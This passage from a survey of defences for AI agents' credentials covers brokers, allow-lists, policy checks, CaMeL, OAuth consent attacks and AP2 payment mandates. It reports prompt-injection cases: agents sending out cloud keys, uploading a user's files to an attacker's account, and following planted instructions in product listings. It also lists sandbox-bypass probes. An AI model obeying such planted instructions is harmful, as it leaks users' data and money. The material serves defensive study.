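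A broker must also handle secrets that arrive during a task, such as an API key that a service creates at the agent's request and returns in its reply. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose that the broker put such a key in a vault, find out what it can do, and give the agent a handle to it only if the task's limits allow that much access. Their reference model accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

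A broker protects only the keys that are moved into it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an audit of healthcare agents that found keys in shell start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the broker design that the paper proposes as a remedy, an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the proxy, within its limits on destinations and request rates, but cannot copy the keys.

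Sharing a broker concentrates the risk. The thefts at Drift and Composio exposed many customers at once because each company stored its customers' tokens. A broker on a laptop holds one person's secrets, but it is only as safe as the laptop. A broker shared by several agents must also identify which agent sent each request. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent's sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) its own random token so that one agent cannot use another's access.

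### Lists of permitted destinations

An outbound allow-list limits which hosts the agent's environment can connect to, so it can stop the agent from sending calendar-sync.example a password it has read in an email, which a broker can't do. The operator lists the hosts that the assistant needs, perhaps calendar.example and a mail server. A firewall blocks every outgoing connection except to a proxy, and the proxy refuses any host not on the list. The request to calendar-sync.example fails whatever it contains and whichever program sends it.

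Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, Claude had no conflicting instruction to notice. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing connections would work in this situation. That conclusion is convincing, although the 25 runs did not test those limits.

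The barrier has to cover every program the agent can start. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so Anthropic advises redirecting their traffic at the network level. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox blocks connections that bypass the proxy. By default, however, the proxy does not decrypt traffic and checks only the host name the program supplies, so code inside the sandbox may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one.

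Operators can test for such gaps. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports on coding agents that ran behind a proxy with a list of 205 approved domains. Before each run, automated probes tried to get around the proxy, for example through nested command shells, raw IP addresses and alternate ports. Other probes checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started another.

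An allow-list can also fail when the agent connects only to approved hosts. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, had to reach api.anthropic.com to function. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now regards each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", since it gives access to every function at that host. The company fixed the flaw with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

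A broker's host check has the same weakness. *Aegis OS* gives the example of a GitHub token that works only at GitHub's own API address. An agent can still use the token there to publish private code in a public note, so data can leak even though the service is genuine and the token never leaves the broker.

More detailed rules can narrow the gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI models, describes a proxy that decrypts each request and applies rules to its host, path and HTTP method. Such a rule could let the assistant read events at calendar.example but not share them. For MCP, the proxy would also have to read the message body, because all tool calls go to one URL.

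How many tasks an allow-list blocks depends on the agent. It will rarely block a scheduling assistant that uses three fixed services, but an agent that looks for new tool servers cannot use one until someone adds it to the list.

### Credentials released only on a matching domain

An agent's login tool can check a page's address before it releases a credential, as password managers and passkeys do:

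1. The user saves a login for calendar.example in the tool.
2. The model reaches a login page and asks the tool to sign in.
3. The tool reads the page's address from the browser and ignores any address that the model supplies.
4. If the address matches the saved one, the tool signs in. At calendar-sync.example it finds no match and releases nothing.

This differs from giving the model an address checker to consult. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, models with such a checker still leaked account information because they had it and could submit it anyway. A login tool also needs to keep the password hidden from the model after filling in the form, since an agent that can read the page might read the password there. Passkeys avoid this problem because they sign a challenge instead of putting a reusable secret on the page.

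The closest published test concerns API keys instead of login pages. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, examined a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. Each stored key has a declared address, and the vault attaches the key only to requests going there. They ran code in the agent's sandbox and made 16 checks, all of which the vault passed:

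- A request to GitHub's API succeeded even though the code that made it contained no key.
- Three services that send back whatever they receive showed no sign of the key.
- OpenAI's API, for which the vault had attached no key, rejected the request as unauthenticated.
- The checks found no key in the sandbox's environment variables or in the usual credential files.

The successful call matters alongside the failed leaks because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. But 16 checks of one product are a small test, and Kenney and colleagues did not examine redirects, attacks that change which server a domain name points to, or a compromised server at the declared address. One stored key did not work because the vault put it in a header when the service expected it in the URL. This leaked nothing, but it shows that somebody has to configure each service correctly.

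Domain matching has limits that no implementation can remove. If a user saves a login at an impostor address such as calendar-sync.example, the tool will not warn them there later. As with audience restriction, matching a whole domain is too broad if several customers share it. If a legitimate service moves its login page to a new domain, the tool will refuse to sign in, and the user may be tempted to paste the password into the conversation.

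### Policy checks on each tool call

Brokers and allow-lists mostly check where a request is going. A policy check at the tool boundary can also take into account what the call does and what the agent has done before. At this boundary, code separate from the model allows, blocks or changes each call the model proposes before the call runs.

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in a calendar. The assistant also has access to email and messaging, so after reading the calendar it searches related emails and messages someone about rescheduling. Its standing permissions allow each call, but the user asked only for free slots. In the paper's design, a trusted component first records that the task allows reading one calendar and contacting nobody.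 A checker compares every later call with that record and blocks the email search before it runs. It bases the decision on what the controller has observed, not on the model's explanation of the call.

In a set of plans written by language models, the checker blocked 92.8% of the steps it should have blocked, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. It took less than a millisecond in 99% of cases. The prototype blocks any step that depends on more than one earlier result, which could hinder an assistant comparing two people's calendars.

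Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets rules for combinations of actions. An agent might have permission to read confidential documents and to send external email, but not to do both in the same session. Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already manipulated the model and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, so the test measures only the policy check. The check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Its guarantee covers only listed combinations, and it does not examine every detail of a call, such as which attendee an invitation names.

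*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes OBPE, a system that keeps the service's credential behind the boundary and also removes or masks protected data in replies before they reach the model. For instance, if an event description contained a password, a rule could delete it before the assistant read the event. The paper compares OBPE with agents whose prompts contained the rules.

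| System | What counted as a failure | Without the check | With it | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga's policy check | Data sent out in AgentDojo tasks | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% | Completion fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings |
| OBPE | Protected data reached the model or its answer, or a forbidden action succeeded | 57.6% | 0.2% | Completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9% |

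The bottom row measures lost work against runs without OBPE, where agents exposed protected data in some of the tasks they completed. When Millstone and colleagues counted only useful work done safely, OBPE raised the rate by about 22 percentage points. The remaining leaks included four answers with a protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. An agent is unlikely to work out a token this way.

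### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outsiders' text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's main parts: a planning model, a quarantined model and an interpreter.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the events. It writes a short program that fetches the events, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana.
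2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the calendar.
3. The quarantined model reads the events and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from outside data and can check a policy before sending it.

An event description that asks the agent to send something to calendar-sync.example can affect the wording of the summary but cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the description. The policy in step 4 addresses a remaining risk that an attacker influences the data in a permitted step, for example by getting private details into a message to the wrong person. The user has to trust the interpreter, the policy and the planning model's reading of the request.

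*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with several agents that call one another. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. These tests used no policies in step 4, so the improvement comes from separating the plan from the data.

Even so, they found an attack that worked while every agent followed CaMeL correctly. A coordinating agent received a summary of job applications that contained a planted instruction. It passed the summary to a messaging agent as part of a request. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The 0.2% average reflected little of this weakness, presumably because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it.

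Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, and none of the benchmark's attacks then succeeded. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, though only modestly fewer with the most capable models. CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever the email says", where the plan has to come from the outside text.

### Tokens narrowed to one task

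If an attacker gets a token, or control of an agent that can use one, the damage depends on what the token allows. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) issues a new token for each part of a task. If the assistant asks a second agent to find free slots, that agent gets a short-lived token that can only read the calendar. The broker also ties the token to the identity of the program it was issued to, so calendar-sync.example can't use it. This design combines short expiry, narrow scopes and proof of possession, but the broker must see and check every call.

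OAuth scopes can narrow a token only so far. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that a scope normally covers a kind of action and not its details. If a user asks the assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday, the assistant needs permission to edit events, which would also let it move every other meeting. In their system, PAuth, the user's request itself sets the limit:

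1. The user submits the task, and the servers involved receive it.
2. Calendar.example uses a language model to translate the task into the exact call it should expect, moving that one meeting to Friday.
3. If a detail such as the new time comes from another server, that server signs it so that the agent cannot change it.
4. Calendar.example accepts a call that matches and asks the user about any other.

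In the evaluation, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. An altered call might use a different tool or send money to a different person. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully and that each server's model translates it correctly. Four models made no translation errors on one benchmark's tasks, but real requests are often vaguer than test cases. Every server would also need a language model and would see the user's task, which many services may not want.

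### RFC 9700's doubt about clients

In RFC 9700, Lodderstedt and colleagues rejected telling clients where their tokens were safe to use, because they expected many clients not to check the destination. Most of the designs above also check destinations or actions on the client's side, but a separate component does the checking instead of the agent's application code.

The evidence supports keeping credentials and destinations out of the model's control as a defense against prompt injection. In Muruaga's test, a policy check still worked after an attacker had gained control of the model's next call.

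The RFC's doubt, however, was about developers, and someone has to write and configure a broker too. The token managers that Luo and colleagues tested were also separate components, and most had a serious login flaw. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software held up across its products, while the allow-list proxy that Anthropic wrote failed. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* found that agent software still handles secrets without a standard practice.

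Most of the favourable results also assume that every call passes through the checking component. Zhang, Millstone, Zhu and their colleagues all state this condition, which is difficult to meet on a machine where the agent can run other programs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists three remedies. The weakest is a scanner that looks for built-in tools that bypass the gateway. A stronger one is for the operator to make the gateway the only route out of the agent's network. The strongest is to keep all the secrets in the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems: enforcement at run time, and limiting what an agent can do through many small permitted actions.

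Using a separate broker reduces the risk of a leak because a few brokers can serve thousands of agents, and specialists can inspect those few more closely than thousands of clients. But a broker that makes a mistake can still send an impostor a working bearer token. Its operator therefore has good reason to request tokens restricted to one server and, where the service supports it, to bind them to a key that only the broker can use.

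## Approvals that an impostor can obtain or reuse

Brokers and key-bound tokens protect access that an agent already has. An attacker can bypass both by persuading the user to approve the attacker's own request, or by reusing an approval that the user gave for something else. Both attacks work without leaking an existing token, because the honest authorization server follows its rules and issues new access to the wrong party or for something the user didn't want.

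OAuth's other defences help little here because the issuer and the token's audience are both correct. If the attacker's own software requests the token, the authorization server binds it to the attacker's key, so key binding doesn't stop the attacker from using it.

### Consent phishing

In the simplest version, the attacker registers an application at calendar.example's authorization server and sends the user a link to the genuine login page. The user logs in and clicks "approve", and the attacker's application receives the token. The usual advice about phishing fails here, as the security blogger hi120ki explains in *Weaponize the MCP*. Checking the domain doesn't expose the attack because the address is correct, and a passkey works normally because the user is logging in to the real site. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker's application started the login and holds the verifier.

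Registering an application used to take some effort. Google, for example, asks for a company name, a domain and contact details. Servers that offer MCP's automatic registration let anyone skip this, and an attacker whose application is blocked can immediately register another. MCP's preferred alternative is a published client document, which at least requires a domain that operators can block.

hi120ki recommends that authorization servers limit automatically registered clients to a list of low-risk scopes, warn users that the request comes through MCP, and monitor redirect URIs. Most MCP clients run on the user's machine and have the browser return to `localhost`, so a redirect to a remote server deserves a closer look. But a `localhost` address doesn't identify the program that is listening there. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that published client documents cannot prevent this kind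 of impersonation. It requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the redirect URI, and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only `localhost`.

### Consent reused behind a shared broker

Würtele and colleagues use "broker" for a service that handles logins for several applications. It acts as an OAuth client towards the authorization server. In a shared consent attack, the broker is honest but has registered only once for all the applications it serves:

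1. The user connects the scheduling assistant. The broker sends the browser to calendar.example under the broker's client identifier, and the user approves.
2. A hostile application that uses the same broker starts another login in the user's browser.
3. Calendar.example receives the same client identifier, finds the earlier approval and skips the consent screen.
4. The broker gives the hostile application access to the calendar.

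Calendar.example cannot tell the two applications apart. The draft therefore requires the broker to do at least one of two things. It can use a separate registration at calendar.example for each application, so that the user's consent covers only that application. Or it can show its own consent screen that names the application, and store the answer for that application alone. Separate registrations spare the user a second screen, but someone has to set them up at every service the broker works with. Neither measure requires changes to the authorization server. Applications under common control, such as those of one company, may share a registration.

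The draft cites a study of website logins by Innocenti, Jannett and colleagues. According to the abstract published with the study's data, *Identity Broker Analysis*, a quarter of websites with single sign-on use a broker, and the researchers found flaws in more than 50 brokers that affected over 2,000 websites. These totals cover several kinds of flaw, so they don't show how many brokers reused consent. The draft's definition of a broker seems broad enough to include a token manager that uses one registration for all its customers' agents.

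### A login that the attacker starts and the victim finishes

In the session fixation attack that Luo and colleagues found at 40 vendors, the attacker and the victim both use the honest assistant:

1. The attacker, who has an account with the assistant, asks to connect a calendar and receives a login link.
2. The attacker sends this link to the victim.
3. The victim logs in at calendar.example and approves. If the victim has connected the assistant before, this screen may not appear.
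4. The browser returns to the assistant's server with a value that identifies the attacker's session, and the server stores the token for the victim's calendar under the attacker's account.

The attacker can then ask the assistant to read the victim's calendar.

The flaw often comes from a workaround for phone apps, which usually open the login page in a separate browser where the user isn't logged in to the assistant. Würtele and colleagues describe how developers get around this by putting a session identifier in the link. Whoever opens the link then completes the login for the account tied to that identifier.

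PKCE doesn't stop the attack because it only links the authorization request to the later token request, and the assistant's server makes both. The `state` value can also come back unaltered and still identify the attacker's session. Proof of possession wouldn't help either, since the assistant's server holds the key and would use it for the attacker's account as it would for any other.

The draft requires the client to confirm that the same user started and finished the login before it requests the token. If the user's session isn't available where the browser returns, the client can ask the user to log in again there, or redirect the browser to the original site or app and check there. An attacker must not be able to change the address of that redirect. Amazon fixed Bedrock AgentCore with this kind of redirect.

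Luo and colleagues also wrote a scanner for Android apps. Of 27 apps that link outside accounts, 23 were vulnerable, and the scanner identified 20 of those with no false alarms. A similar flaw affected Vaultwarden, a self-hosted password manager. According to Santh's *Pre-authentication session fixation in Vaultwarden SSO* (2026), an attacker without an account could take over the account of any single sign-on user they could lead through a login, even though the login used PKCE. Version 1.36.0 fixes the flaw.

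### MCP proxies with one fixed identity

The MCP servers that Obsidian Security examined were brokers of this kind. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls such servers proxies and the attack on them a "confused deputy" problem, and lists four conditions that must all hold:

- The proxy uses a fixed client identifier at the outside authorization server.
- MCP clients can register with the proxy automatically.
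- The outside server remembers the user's consent in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't get separate consent for each MCP client before it forwards the login.

The arrangement is common. Zhou and colleagues found that 68% of the 119 MCP servers they tested also act as a client of another service, though not all of these will meet the four conditions.

The proxy's operator directly controls the last condition. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the outside server. For a new client, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access requested at the outside service and the redirect URI. Obsidian Security found proxies whose consent prompts left out the name or the destination, which gave users little basis for refusing.

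Obsidian Security showed that an attacker could bypass the consent page on Square's proxy by approving it in their own browser, copying the link to the next step and sending that link to the victim. The link took the victim straight to Square's authorization server, which had a record of an earlier approval and didn't show a consent prompt. Under MCP's guidance, the proxy prevents this by storing a random value for the user's browser session after the user approves, and rejecting any login that returns without it. If the proxy stored the value before the approval, an attacker could still bypass the consent page.

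### Tying an approval to a recipient and an act

A consent screen should identify who will receive the access. The client usually supplies its own name when it registers automatically, so an attacker can call an application "Calendar Assistant". The hostname in the redirect URI is better evidence because the authorization code will go there, but it helps only users who know which hostname to expect.

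The approval should also specify what the access is for. An ordinary scope such as "make payments" covers any payment to anyone. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, which Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published in 2023, lets a client describe the act in a structured field called `authorization_details`. If the assistant has to pay for a meeting room, the field might contain:

```
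[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "45.00" },
  "creditorName": "Example Rooms",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "..." }
}]
```

The `type` determines which other fields are allowed. The bank's authorization server can show the user the amount and payee, then attach the same details to the token so the payment server can enforce them. PAuth, the task-scoped system described earlier, applies a similar limit by deriving the permitted call from the user's request.

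European Union rules require this connection for many online payments and call it "dynamic linking". The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment is valid only for that amount and payee.

Structured details don't stop an attacker's application from requesting the same payment and obtaining a token, but that token would only let the attacker pay Example Rooms €45. Calendar access can't be restricted to a payee in this way, and anyone who can read the appointments can copy them. For that kind of access, the user's approval has to identify the right recipient.

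### Signed permissions in agent payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed permissions called mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is present:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts one mandate for the merchant and another for the payment provider. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout.
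3. A program called the Trusted Surface, which doesn't use a language model, shows the mandates to the user and gets them signed after the user approves.
4. The merchant and the payment provider each verify the signatures and the hash.

The hash prevents anyone from applying the approval to a different cart. A user who will be away instead signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and can set a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its private key, and the other parties check that the purchase is within the limits.

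AP2's designers assume that an attacker may control any language model involved, and they rely on the limits to contain the damage. But the limits are optional. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for users who are present, leaves both limits empty.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They asked a shopping agent for basketball shoes and planted instructions in a product description. The agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instructions. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data from the agent and succeeded twice. The signatures remained valid. Ten trials of one task with one model are too few to give a precise success rate.

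Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on AP2's sample agent for users who are present. All the attacks came from text in a merchant's listing.

| What the text changed | Successful trials | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 90% of 50 | Stop the agent from choosing the account |
| The items, prices or payee in the cart | 56% of 50 | Compare the cart with the offer displayed |
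| Which of the displayed products the agent chose | 73.3% of 90 | Ask the user to confirm the extra cost |

The first attack exposed a description of another customer's card, such as its last four digits, but not a working credential. AP2's mandates can't prevent it because the lookup happens before there is a cart to sign. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked when the paper was written.

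These success rates are for a persistent attacker. Louck and colleagues reworded the first two attacks over three rounds, which raised success from 32% to 90% for the first and from 14% to 56% for the second. They also used small Google models, the default in AP2's sample agents. The third attack succeeded in 41.1% of trials with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. It used a false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, and contained no command for a model to reject.

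Louck and colleagues applied the limits to recorded results from 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments that the agents had redirected to an attacker, and a ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated payments. But the ceiling accepted 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. These results are good evidence for tying approvals to a payee and an amount, at least when the limits match what the user wanted.

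An attacker may be able to influence the limits themselves. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant writes that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no payee restriction, the user approves it, and the merchant charges $80. The attack also depends on an earlier change to the agent's prompt that weakened the agent's check of the mandate. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the Trusted Surface display the exact maximum, point out any missing payee restriction, refuse a maximum above the user's limit, and require explicit approval for an unrestricted payee.

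### Whether people notice a wrong recipient

Aviv and colleagues assumed that the user would approve the camera mandate and did not test this on people. Louck and colleagues had no human participants, so their rates measure what the agents did, not how many purchases users would have confirmed. Neither study measured how often someone using an agent notices a wrong payee or recipient. The IETF draft requires consent screens that identify the application but cites no measurement of whether users notice when the application is the wrong one.

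Even a careful user can't spot some of these attacks from what's on screen. When an authorization server reuses consent behind a broker, it shows no screen. In session fixation, the screen correctly names the legitimate assistant but doesn't show that the access will go to someone else's account. Careful reading can help with consent phishing and payments if the screen shows the real destination.

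Asking users for approval more often can also interrupt legitimate purchases. Louck and colleagues proposed requiring confirmation whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 carts that the third attack had changed, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had set no budget. It interrupted none of the eight such requests with a budget. People who see these prompts on ordinary purchases may start approving them without reading, so a budget set in advance is probably the better protection.
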